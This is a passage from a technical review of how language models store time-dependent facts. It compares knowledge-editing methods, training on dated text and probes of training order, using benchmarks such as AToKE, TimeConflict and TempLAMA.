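A store with two-dimensional keys and values shows why the old answer disappears for its own period as well. Let the key for "the chancellor of Germany" be (1, 0), the value for Scholz (1, 0) and the value for Merz (0, 1). Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula. Before the edit, the matrix, with its rows separated by a semicolon, is

W = [1 0; 0 0]

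which sends the key (1, 0) to Scholz. The gap is Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), since the denominator is 1. Adding Λ times the row (1, 0) gives

Ŵ = [0 0; 1 0]

and this sends the key (1, 0) to Merz, as intended.

Suppose a question about 2023 produces a slightly different key, (0.9, 0.44). The original matrix returned (0.9, 0) for this key, a slightly weakened Scholz. The edited matrix returns (0, 0.9), an equally weakened Merz with no Scholz component. In general, when C is the identity and k\* has length 1, the output for a key k changes by k · k\* times the full change, which is 0.9 here. The more the key for a question about the past resembles the key for the present, the more the edit affects its answer.

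The keys are often identical, because in models of this kind the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The chancellor of Germany in 2023 was", the date comes after "Germany", so it cannot affect the key. A date can affect the key only if it comes earlier, as in "In 2023, the chancellor of Germany was".

When the keys differ, one matrix can hold both answers. For (1, 0) to return Merz and (0.9, 0.44) to return Scholz, the matrix's second column would have to be (2.27, −2.05). That column was originally zero, so the change would add a large unwanted term to the output for any other fact whose key used the second direction.

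### How much history editors lose

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, measured this loss in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Their benchmark, AToKE, consists of 8,820 chains of successive facts from the YAGO knowledge base, such as the presidents of the United States with the years of their terms. For each chain, they found the latest fact the model could recall and edited the model to give the next one instead. They added an invented successor to the end of every chain so that there would always be a next fact.

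They then asked for both the new and the old answer, once with dates ("Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?") and once with relative words such as "current" or "previous". The table shows the percentage of correct answers after one edit. The editor MEND computes the weight change with a small auxiliary network, and METO is Yin and colleagues' addition to the editors.

| Editor | New answer, dated | New answer, "current" | Old answer, dated | Old answer, "previous" |
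| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 100.0 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 75.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MEND | 80.5 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| ROME with METO | 99.9 | 78.9 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.4 | 74.1 | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| MEND with METO | 83.3 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.2 |

ROME and MEMIT inserted the new answer almost perfectly, but the edited models hardly ever gave the old one, even when the question stated the years when it was correct. Yin and colleagues had included the dates in the editing text, but this did not confine the edit to those dates. We would expect this from the two-dimensional example.

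These figures don't show how much of the history GPT-J could produce before editing. Yin and colleagues selected facts that it could recall, but they don't report the unedited model's score on the dated questions. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-2 XL, using a version of CounterFact with added dates. The unedited model gave the old answer for the old date in 16.2% of cases. ROME lowered this to 1.8% and AlphaEdit to 1.5%, even though Huang and colleagues had set both editors to write the old fact as well as the new one. So editing does reduce recall of the history, but from a much lower starting level than the near-perfect scores for new answers might suggest.

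METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective) changes how an editor is used in two ways. It writes the old fact into the model again together with the new one, each with its dates. It also edits the model to predict the dates themselves, for example to continue "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". This second change makes an end date part of what the model has to produce. But Yin and colleagues do not report separate results for the two changes, so the gains may come mostly from writing the old fact again.

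The questions about the "previous" holder come closer than the dated ones to testing whether a model knows that one answer replaced another. A model can answer a dated question by matching a year to a name, but to answer a "previous" question it has to know the order of the names. The best score with METO on the "previous" questions was 30.2%.

Repeated edits made the results worse. Yin and colleagues wrote a whole chain of successive holders into the model, one edit at a time, and then asked about all the earlier holders. ROME and MEMIT each scored about 0.3% without METO, and 16% and 22% respectively with it. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes the same pattern for the richest person in the world, where successive edits left the model with one dominant answer for every date.

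### Keeping the dates outside the model

One way around the problem is to leave the weights unchanged and store the facts in an external graph. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a system called TEMPLE-MQA. Each link in the graph runs from a subject to an answer and is labelled with a relation, a start date and an end date. A language model extracts the subject, relation and dates from the question, and the system then searches the graph for a matching link. If no link is similar enough, the language model answers from its own weights.

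With GPT-J as its language model, the system correctly answered 98.0% of AToKE's questions that specify a date and ask about new facts, and 97.3% of those about old facts. It keeps the old fact because it stores the new one in a separate entry.

However, the questions may have suited the search rule unusually well. The rule, as Cheng and colleagues write it, keeps only links whose whole period falls within the question's period. AToKE's questions tend to give the full period, so the links match. For a question about 2023 alone, the search would miss a link for Scholz that runs from 2021 to 2025, unless the actual program uses a looser rule than the printed one. Cheng and colleagues also did not test questions with "current" or "previous", because their system needs an explicit date.

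*EvoWiki* (2026) is a system that tracks what was decided across a series of meetings. It gives each entry an effective date and a lifecycle label, and it keeps superseded entries together with the evidence for them. This is very nearly the tag that the five tests require, but it is stored in a database, so the language model can read the label without having any such distinction in its weights.

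### How an unedited model uses a date

Unedited models can answer some dated questions correctly, so Huang and colleagues reasoned that the models must have some way of using the date. To find it, they repeated Meng and colleagues' tracing on Llama 3 8B, adding noise to the subject in some runs and to the date in others. The method works only for facts that the model already gets right, which left 533 records.

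The date had almost no influence on the lookup of the subject. The largest effect was in the MLP of layer 4, at the subject's last token, and it nearly vanished when the noise was on the date instead. Huang and colleagues also compared the vectors at this token for two prompts that had the same subject but different dates. In layers 4 to 8, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

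The date takes a different path, with attention carrying it directly to the last token of the prompt. This effect is strongest in layers 10 to 15. Information about the subject reaches the last token at around layer 16, and the similarity between the last-token vectors for the two dates then falls from about 0.82 to 0.70. Huang and colleagues infer that the model first retrieves something general about the subject and then uses the date to select an answer from it.

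A further experiment broadly supports this account. It shows that the edited model needs the date, but picks it up in earlier layers than the tracing alone would suggest. Cutting the attention from the last token to the date in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of facts with both dated answers right from 74% to 23%, while the answers to undated questions stayed the same. The same cut in layers 9 to 15, where the tracing had found the strongest effects, changed nothing.

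Huang and colleagues conclude that an edit at the subject's last token cannot give different answers for different dates. For any change ΔW in the weights,

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖

where k_new and k_old are the subject's keys in the prompts with the new and the old date. Since the keys are almost equal, they argue, the results must be too, and they call this a geometric limit.

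That claim is too strong, because the inequality rules out different results only if the keys are identical, as they are when the date follows the subject. Otherwise, separating the dates is possible but takes a large change in the weights. In the two-dimensional example, keys with a similarity of 0.97 would require a second column of about (4.1, −4.0), nearly twice as large as before. This is a good reason to look for another method, but it does not prove that the direct method must fail.

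### One vector for both answers

PRISM Edit, Huang and colleagues' method, writes a single value for the subject and relies on the later layers to read different answers from it. One of their records concerns Toronto, whose mayor was John Tory until February 2023 and has been Olivia Chow since July 2023. Let v₀ be the model's present vector for Toronto at the chosen layer. The method searches for an addition δ that minimises

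L_new + λ_old L_old + λ_bare L_bare + Ω(δ)

and then writes v\* = v₀ + δ into the weights. Each L is the negative log-probability of the desired answer to one prompt: Chow after the new date, Tory after the old date, and Chow when the prompt has no date. The two λ set the weight of the last two terms, and Huang and colleagues use 2 for both. Ω(δ) penalises large changes and side effects.

Inserting v\* directly into layer 8, with the rest of the network unchanged, produced the right answer for the new date, the old date and the undated prompt in 98% of cases in a test on 100 facts. A vector optimised only for the new answer was right for the new date in 100% of cases and for the undated prompt in 97%, but it gave the old answer for the old date in only 2%. Without any insertion, the model gave the old answer for the old date in 92% of cases. This result reproduces the two-dimensional example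 in a real network, and is the clearest evidence that an ordinary edit removes the old answer even for the period when it was correct.

Huang and colleagues built the TimeConflict benchmark from Wikidata for their main comparison. It contains 22,708 changes in 24 relations, all since January 2023. They wrote 1,000 of these changes into Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, and counted an answer as correct only if the generated text contained the right name. MEMIT and AlphaEdit received the old and new facts as two separate edits. The table shows the percentages for real changes.

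| Editor | New answer for new date | Old answer for old date | Both correct | New answer, no date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |

ROME scored zero in every column. The unedited model got some of the old answers right, so the long series of edits had probably ruined the model's ability to answer at all. This is unsurprising, because ROME was designed to edit a single fact.

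PRISM Edit is clearly better than the others here, though it gets both dates right for little more than a third of the facts. On the dated version of CounterFact, it reached 82.4%, against 46.8% for AlphaEdit. Its score on TimeConflict fell to 22.8% when Huang and colleagues replaced the real successors with randomly chosen names. Some of that drop may have occurred because Llama 3's training text already included some of the real successors. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) found such contamination in another set of real changes, where an unedited Qwen 2.5 model correctly answered 60.8% of two-step questions about the "new" facts.

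Most of PRISM Edit's failures seem to happen when it writes the vector into the weights. The edit failed for 26 of 100 facts from the dated CounterFact, and in 25 of these cases the vector still worked when inserted directly. The failed edits lost the new answer more often than the old one.

The results for GPT-J fit the theory behind the method less well. AlphaEdit got both dates right for 95.3% of the real changes, almost as many as PRISM Edit's 97.7%. It had received the two facts as independent edits, which should not work at that kind of site if the geometric argument is right. Perhaps GPT-J's keys differ enough between dates for this to work, or perhaps the two edits blended into a vector from which the later layers could recover either fact. Huang and colleagues suggest that both methods were close to the maximum on GPT-J. The methods still differed widely on undated questions, where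 PRISM Edit scored 91.2% and AlphaEdit 48.0%.

### Does the edit mark the old answer as expired?

PRISM Edit directly targets two of the five tests by training the model to name the new holder when the prompt has no date and the old holder when it has the old date. But nothing in its objective relates the two answers to each other. The dates are just words in the prompts, so replacing "in 2022" and "in 2024" with "in the novel" and "in the film" would leave the calculation unchanged, and no one would say that the film's answer had superseded the novel's. Huang and colleagues expect the mechanism to work for contexts other than time.

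When Huang and colleagues left out the undated term and set the weight λ_old to 2, the edited model gave the new answer for the new date in 73% of cases and the old answer for the old date in 77%, but without a date it gave the new answer in only 39%. This is some evidence that the model had not recorded which answer came later, since it could have used that information to answer a question about the present. Adding the undated term raised the figure to 74%, so the editor seems to have to write the correct default as one more association. These percentages come from only 100 facts, and Huang and colleagues do not say how many of the wrong undated answers named the old holder.

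This kind of default also goes out of date. When Toronto next changes its mayor, the model will still answer "Chow" to the undated question until somebody edits it again, and that edit will have to make Chow the answer only for questions about her time in office.

Three further tests would help to distinguish a model that routes by date from one that has recorded that a fact was superseded. The simplest is to ask the edited model whether Tory is the mayor of Toronto, which neither Yin and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues do. PRISM Edit is designed to keep Tory available in the vector for Toronto, so the model might well accept both names, as Davidson and colleagues' models accepted both cures. The second is to ask who the "previous" mayor was, which Yin and colleagues did but Huang and colleagues did not. The third is to ask about years that the edit never mentioned. A model that had learned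 when Tory's term began and ended should name him for 2016 as readily as for 2022, whereas a model that had only linked a name to one date might not.

The unedited model's behaviour is more encouraging than the edits. For facts it knows, it gives different answers about the same subject depending on the date. This could not come from a single overall level of familiarity for each name. It could come from familiarity that varies with the date, which the counting rule predicts when dates and names occur together in the training text. The tracing shows that ordinary training can store more than one version of a fact, each tied to its period, but it does not show that the model represents the older version as expired.

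*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* proposes training the model on the reason for a change along with the new fact. In principle, this supplies what PRISM Edit's objective lacks, because a sentence explaining that Tory resigned connects the two mayors and shows which came first.

*Engram Injection* (2026) handles undated questions differently, by making its edits depend on a clock. On CounterFact, 96% to 100% of edits succeeded with the clock running, and at most 12% succeeded when the experimenters froze it. For times before the update, the model preferred the old answer in 99% of cases. With such a clock, the model can give the current answer to a question that mentions no date, and an edit written in advance could take effect on the right day. However, the clock has to be added to the model, and someone still has to supply the date on which each answer changes.

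## Training on text that says when each version was true

An editor such as PRISM Edit needs someone to supply the dates for every fact it changes. Training text could supply dates for many more facts, and in the chancellor example a year in the context was enough to change which name was the best prediction. But few sentences include their own year, so researchers have tried adding it.

### A year in front of every sentence

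The simplest way to show a model when a text was written is to put the year of publication in front of it, as Dhingra, Cole and colleagues did in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). They started with a version of T5, a Google model that fills gaps in a passage, that has about 740 million weights. They trained it further on sentences from news articles published between 2010 and 2018, removing a name or date from each for the model to fill in. A model called Uniform received only the sentences, while one called Temporal received the same sentences with a prefix such as "year: 2014". They also trained nine models, one for each year, and sent each question to the model for its year.

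Their test, TempLAMA, has 50,310 queries built from the Wikidata knowledge base, each about a particular year from 2010 to 2020. The queries cover nine relations, such as an athlete's team or a country's head of government. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", the right answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The scores in the table measure word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

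| Model | 2010–2018 | 2019–2020 | All years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Temporal | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |

The prefix improved results by 1.6 points overall. The improvement was 2.1 points in a version with 11 billion weights, and there was none in a version with 110 million.

These gains are small, but TempLAMA leaves little room for larger ones. Tan, Ng and Bing (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*, point out that for 70.69% of its questions, the correct answer is the subject's most frequent one. A model could get all of those questions right through familiarity alone, by giving that answer and ignoring the year.

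The individual errors show more clearly what the prefix does. Dhingra and colleagues picked examples from questions that only the Temporal model got right. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, the Temporal model answered David Cameron, while the Uniform model answered Theresa May. When asked who was mayor of New York in 2016, the Temporal model answered Bill de Blasio, while the Uniform model answered Michael Bloomberg, who had left office. They report that the Uniform model often gave whichever answer was more prominent in the news over the whole period, as the counting rule predicts for text without dates.

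The prefix made a larger difference when Dhingra and colleagues updated both models by training them on mixtures of articles from 2019 and earlier years. The Uniform model improved on 2019 but got worse on the earlier years. The Temporal model also improved on 2019, and it lost very little on the earlier years as long as the new articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture. With equal shares, it matched a model retrained on everything for 300,000 steps after only 10,000 more steps. This fits the earlier argument that a date can stop replay from undoing an update, although the scores are averages over many facts and do not track individual facts that changed.

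The publication year is only a rough guide to when a fact was true, because an article from 2015 may describe events from 2010. But it was usually the only date available, since just 2.1% of the news sentences included their publication year.

Training on dated text also taught the model something about which facts tend to change. Dhingra and colleagues took answers that were right for 2018 and asked for the same facts in each year up to 2029. The Temporal model's confidence in the 2018 answer fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had stayed the same, although it could not give the new answers.

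### How a year selects an answer

Open models trained on ordinary text can also give different answers for different years. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how four such models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, do this. The study used TempLAMA but kept only subjects for which a model gave correct and different answers for at least two years, so a model could not succeed by always giving the most frequent answer.

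They compared pairs of prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and the same words with 2020. When they copied the activations at the last token of the name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, the answer for 2010 became more likely and the answer for 2020 less likely, while the answers for other years hardly changed. Applying a general "2010" shift to the activations, estimated from other people's names, produced at most about a quarter of the effect. So by the end of the name, the model has combined the person with the year.

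The year also reaches the answer by a second route. The last token of the prompt attends directly to the year, and MLPs in the upper layers turn this signal into a preference for one name. Either route alone could favour the right answer, and their effects roughly added up.

Huang and colleagues had found almost only the direct route in Llama 3 8B. They compared the subject's vectors in layers 4 to 8, while the effect Niwa and colleagues found at the name was strongest in the middle layers, which may explain part of the difference. If an edit at the subject's name can use the year, it would have to act in those later layers, and the year would have to come first in the sentence, as it always did in these prompts.

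### Teaching both versions with their periods

A year prefix gives the date of a text but not how long each fact in it stayed true. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, gave a model this information directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages, using 8,819 cases from AToKE, the benchmark of successive facts on which weight editing had made models lose nearly all the old answers.

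The first stage was continued pretraining, which means more next-token training on new text. The researchers wrote four sentences for each case. For the footballer Brian Kidd, two stated the old fact: "From 1967 to 1974, Brian Kidd was a player of Manchester United F.C." and "Brian Kidd's team was previously Manchester United F.C." The other two stated the new fact, that he played for Arsenal, one with dates and one without. The researchers had each sentence paraphrased ten times and added a question and answer for every version, which made 88 short texts per case, half of them about the old fact.

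In the second stage, they trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred over the other. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after each stage, and after a standard version of the second stage for comparison.

| Training | New fact, dated | New fact, undated | Old fact, dated | Old fact, "previous" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
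| None | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.179 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.974 | 0.885 |
| Then standard preference training | 0.608 | 0.633 | 0.823 | 0.887 | 0.738 |
| Then style-debiased preference training | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

The best weight editor scored 0.303 on dated questions about old facts. Continued pretraining alone reached 0.782, so most of the improvement came from the dated text and questions. Adding the new kind of preference training raised the score to 0.954.

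The comparison with model-editing methods is loose. Those methods were tested on an older model, GPT-J, and had to insert each fact with a small change to the weights. Yamamoto and Kawahara retrained all the weights on all the cases together. They also scored answers differently, using GPT-5 mini to judge whether each answer contained the right name and nothing that contradicted it.

### Why the standard loss did damage

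Standard preference training lowered the average from 0.885 to 0.738. The preferred answers were all correct, but the rejected answers caused the drop.

The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let c be the preferred answer and r the rejected one, π the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability it gave before this stage. DPO minimises

−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log [π(c) / π(r)] − log [π₀(c) / π₀(r)]

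and β is a constant that limits how far the model moves. The loss falls as Δ grows, so training makes c more probable relative to r. This is useful if r is wrong.

Yamamoto and Kawahara used the reference answer as c and took r from the model's own answers. After the first stage, however, the model's answer was already factually correct in 85.2% of the pairs and differed from the reference only in style, such as length or wording. If the reference is "Arsenal F.C." and the model writes "He played for Arsenal", DPO makes that correct answer less likely.

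Results for two other models support this explanation. For Qwen3 8B, 86.8% of the rejected answers were correct, and standard DPO lowered the average score by 0.359. For the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, which had learned less in the first stage, 26.6% were correct, and the score fell by 0.011.

The damage fell mainly on the new facts. In Llama, the score for dated questions about new facts dropped from 0.905 to 0.608, while the score for dated questions about old facts rose a little, from 0.782 to 0.823. Pushing down correct answers explains why the average fell, but not why scores for the new facts fell most.

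Yamamoto and Kawahara repaired the loss by reversing some of the pairs. GPT-5 mini judged whether each rejected answer was factually correct. Pairs with a wrong answer kept their direction. In the other pairs the model's own answer became the preferred one, with a weight of

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a wrong answer. Here p is 0.148, so w is about 0.174. In every 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards the style of the reference answers. The other 852 push it away from that style, and with their lower weight they also add up to 148. The two pushes cancel, which leaves mostly the factual corrections from the 148 pairs.

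The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same for every pair. As a side effect, about 18% of the model's answers ran to more than 1,000 words, mostly by repeating one or two sentences. These answers still counted as correct if they contained the right name. The whole procedure also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.773 to 0.474, with most of the drop during continued pretraining.

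### What the dated questions leave open

The training text gave the period for every old fact, and where it gave no dates, it marked the old fact with "previously". The result therefore shows that a language model can learn to keep two versions of a fact apart, mostly through ordinary next-token training, but not that it would infer the periods from a news archive.

The test questions also closely resembled the training questions. Only 3.5% were identical, and leaving those out made almost no difference, but all of them followed the same templates, and the dated half gave the same full periods. A model could answer a dated question by linking "from 1967 to 1974" to Manchester United as a fixed phrase. Asking about 1970 alone would show whether it had learned that the fact held throughout the period. The model was also never given the old answer to accept or reject, so we don't know whether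 it would also have agreed that Kidd plays for Manchester United.

Kidd's team is an odd example of a current fact. According to the training text, he played for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, yet the undated version of the new fact was "Brian Kidd's team is Arsenal F.C." The benchmark calls a fact new if it follows the other fact in the pair, even if it stopped being true decades ago. The model learned the order of the two clubs and learned to put the later one in the present tense, which a proper record of the dates would have contradicted.

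The errors look more like the interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues described than like confusion about time periods. Style-debiased training caused Qwen3 to miss some dated questions about new facts that it had previously answered correctly. In 71.8% of these cases, it gave an answer that belonged to another subject, and in only 5.0% did it give the old answer for the same subject.

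### How well ordinary training dates a fact

Without such training, models place facts in time much less reliably. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) built a test called TimeStress from 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period in the past. They tested 18 models from four families. The largest model was Llama 3.1 70B.

The test compares the probability of the same answer after two different dates. A model passes one comparison if

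P(Obama | "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?") > P(Obama | "In 1998, who was the president of the USA?")

TimeStress compares the same answer under different dates, so the answer's general familiarity cancels out. It therefore separates familiarity from the effect of the date better than TempLAMA does. But it doesn't compare rival answers, so a model could pass and still assign George W. Bush a higher probability than Obama as US president in 2011.

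In the published version of *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, the best model passed every comparison for only 11% of the facts. An earlier version reported 6%, and the more detailed figures below come from that version.

The standard is very strict. An average fact has 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, each set divided equally among years, months and days. Only dates of the same kind are compared, which makes about 270 comparisons. A model with an independent 99% chance of passing each one would pass them all for only about 7% of facts. In practice the comparisons aren't independent, because one badly judged date can cause many failures, so a model that good would probably pass them all for more than 7% of facts. Still, a model that scores 11% could place most facts at roughly the right time.

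On average, the five most robust models passed between 72% and 83% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Some errors were large even for facts a model mostly got right. Among facts for which a model passed at least 95% of the comparisons, 9% of the wrong dates that beat a correct one were off from the midpoint of the period when the fact was true by at least three times the period's length. For Obama's eight years in office, that would mean a date before 1989 or after 2037.

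Models were also inconsistent across levels of date precision. When a model made no mistakes about a fact at one level, such as years, it still made at least one mistake at another, such as months, in 38% of cases. A person who knows that Obama was president throughout 2011 can infer that he was president in March of that year.

These errors are what one would expect if models store how often a name occurs near a date. The probability of the answer was highest inside the correct period and declined gradually outside it. An exact record of start and end dates would produce a much steeper drop. However, the curve is an average over 18 models and all the facts, which would smooth out some steep drops even if each model had them. The probability was also well above that for incorrect years in the years when a fact began or ended. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest this is because training text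 mentions those years more often in connection with the fact.

### Reciting a change and using it

Training text can also describe a change without listing when each version was true, as when a news article reports that a company has closed its shops or a festival has lost its sponsor. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, tested whether models learn to use such a change as well as repeat it. In their illustration, a model has learned that the clothing chain H&M left Russia, but still recommends H&M to someone who asks about shopping in Moscow.

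The researchers invented one change for each of 1,000 real people, companies, places and other subjects. GPT-4o wrote five news articles about each change, and the researchers mixed these with real news about the same subjects. They kept a change only if, before training, the model being tested accepted the old fact and rejected the new one. After continuing the model's pretraining, they asked it 6,260 questions. About 4,200 asked for details of the changes, 2,000 were multiple-choice, and 60 required the model to use a change that the question did not mention.

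Li and Goyal also proposed a different way of training, called memory-conditioned training. It works in three steps:

1. Before training, the model writes a short encyclopedia article about each subject, which records what it already believes.
2. During training, a random piece of this article goes in front of each news article about the subject. The loss ignores the piece, so training does not reinforce it, but the model has to predict the news with its old knowledge in view.
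3. When it answers a question, the model first writes down what it remembers about the subject.

The idea is that a model may have stored the new fact and still give the old one, because the question resembles the older text that taught it the old fact. Putting the old knowledge before the news in the training text makes the old context lead to the new fact.

In half of the multiple-choice questions, the old fact was one of the four options. The table shows how often models chose the new fact and the old one. Before answering, all the trained models wrote out what they recalled, which makes the comparison fairer.

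| Method | Llama, new | Llama, old | Mistral, new | Mistral, old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining | 17.3% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 88.3% |
| The same with rephrased articles added | 19.7% | 66.1% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Memory-conditioned training | 45.1% | 45.4% | 34.5% | 57.8% |
| No training, articles found by search | 82.2% | 15.9% | 74.5% | 20.8% |

Memory-conditioned training beat the next best training method by 25.4 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Mistral 7B rephrasing the articles worked better. Much of the gain depended on the third step, without which the Llama model chose the new fact only 7.6% of the time.

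The models had learned more than these figures show. When all the wrong options were invented, the memory-conditioned models chose the new fact in 60.7% of cases for Llama and 71.0% for Mistral. When the old fact was added to the options, they often chose it over the new one. This failure differs from the multi-verse state, in which models had switched to the new answer but failed to reject the old one. Five articles may have been too few to outweigh what the models had learned in pretraining, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim.

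After training, the models predicted text about the new facts much better than text about the old ones, yet they still preferred the old facts, which is hard to explain by familiarity alone. They also predicted the articles equally well whether or not they answered the corresponding question correctly. As with the sentences about Zorvathine, though, names and phrasing may account for much of this.

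The models did worst on the 60 indirect questions. One question asked which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsored, after the Edinburgh International Science Festival had given up all private sponsorship. The model listed the festival. Li and Goyal chose subjects for which both models had answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 78% to 85% of the answers still relied on the old fact. Memory-conditioned training made no clear difference.

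Only 0.3% to 3.0% of the answers reflected the new fact, but this may understate how many were correct. A correct list of sponsored events would leave the festival out, and such an answer could be counted as reflecting neither version. About 15% to 22% of the answers were counted that way. The high share of answers that reflected the old fact is therefore more informative.

Some of this failure has little to do with what the weights store. Even with the right articles in the prompt, 25.5% of the answers relied on the old fact. The articles reported the change, but the question did not mention the festival, and nothing prompted the model to check whether the sponsorship was still in place.

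## Whether a model records when it learned something

Dates in the training text can help a language model distinguish two versions of a fact, and the order of training could too. If the model kept a record of when it learned each fact, and its developers trained it on news as it came out, it could resolve a conflict by choosing the version it learned later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for such a record in *Fresh in memory*, the experiment introduced earlier that separates training order from calendar dates, and found something close to one.

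### Six groups of people in a known order

The researchers gave 16,000 famous people meaningless aliases such as "sjdhf". Each person had four short questions with answers, such as when sjdhf was born or what sjdhf did. They split the people into six groups of about 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

They then asked the model a question in a form not used in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations before it began to answer.

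The researchers averaged the activations over all the people in each group, which gave six averages, c₁ to c₆. They used the difference between the first and the last, c₁ − c₆, averaged over several runs and test questions, as an axis. The six averages lay along this axis in the exact order of training and close to a straight line. The first and last groups are far apart by construction, but the middle four were not used to choose the axis, and random placement would order them correctly only 1 time in 24.

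The same thing happened in four separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases, including two runs whose data was not used to compute the axis. Two of the runs used more natural material, with aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and thousands of different phrasings. Even an axis computed from only the last two groups put the earlier groups in order.

The averages, taken over thousands of people, line up neatly, but the individuals overlap a great deal. The plane that best displays the six averages captures only about 1% of the variation in the activations. The researchers therefore also fitted probes to identify which of two groups a person belonged to. When tested on people they had not been fitted to, the probes distinguished the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, or about 80% with the more natural material. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially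 early ones.

Probe accuracy dropped to chance when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, and when it had not been fine-tuned at all. The effect also appeared in three Qwen 2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with LoRA, where the probes reached about 85%. It did not depend on repeating the same examples, since one pass through five times as many examples per person gave the same accuracy as five passes through the original number.

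### Getting the model to name the stage

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of the people left out of the fine-tuning.

This model was trained on two groups, not six, and had to answer A or B, so guessing would have scored 50%. The result shows that the model can use the information in its answers once it is trained to do so. The researchers say they cannot claim that the information affects the answers of a model without this extra training.

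### Recency, or amount of training

A signal that follows training order could reflect when the model first encountered a person, when it last did, or how much it learned. To distinguish the first two, the researchers trained the finished model once more on one of the earlier groups. That group's average moved to the most recent end of the axis, so the signal does not record the first encounter. Groups originally trained after the repeated one sometimes moved with it and ended up in reverse order, which would not happen if the model had stored a separate date for each group.

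More training on a group also moved its average further towards the recent end, as happened when one stage ran for 15 passes instead of five. The groups stayed in the same order, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in training would change it, for example if a stage of 30 passes came before one of three. If they are right, a person who appeared in a long early stage of training could get the same reading as one who appeared in a short recent stage.

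They also measured groups that the model had not yet trained on. These lay at one end of the axis, the most recent group lay at the other, and older groups lay in between. By the fourth stage, the group trained first had drifted back to where the untrained groups were. A second axis, from people not yet in the training data to people already in it, still separated that first group from the untrained ones and again put all six groups in training order. Ferrando and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes can distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't, and this second axis may well reflect the same signal.

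The most puzzling result came from a seventh stage, which trained the model for 30 passes on all six groups shuffled together. The model had now been trained on every group equally recently, and nothing in this stage rewarded it for keeping them apart. The probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell to about 63%, or about 60% with the natural material. It fell mostly in the first few passes and then hardly changed.

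Plain recency can't explain this. Perhaps the signal follows the average time since *all* the model's encounters with a person, but a rough calculation suggests that this doesn't fit well either. Measure time in passes through one group's data. Before the mixed stage, the model's average encounter with the first group came 25 units earlier than its average encounter with the last. After n mixed passes, each person has had 5 + n encounters, of which only the first five differ in timing, so the gap is

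25 × 5 / (5 + n)

The gap is 12.5 after five mixed passes and 3.6 after 30, so a signal that followed it should have kept fading. The researchers leave the exact interpretation open, but suggest that the difference persists because it does not interfere with the training objective, which therefore does not push gradient descent to remove it.

### Is this familiarity under another name?

Much of the evidence so far is what one would expect if the axis measured familiarity. The model trained on all six groups for the same number of passes, but it had longer to forget the early groups. People it trained on recently, or for longer, would be more familiar, and people it never trained on would be the least familiar. The gaps between the averages also widen towards the recent end, as they would if forgetting were fast at first and then slowed.

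Familiarity also reflects training order in ordinary pretraining. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to let a developer prove that someone else's model derives from hers. The test correlates the known positions of examples in the developer's training run with the log-probabilities that the suspect model gives them. A sharper version first subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated model gives each example, and the difference comes close to familiarity as defined here.

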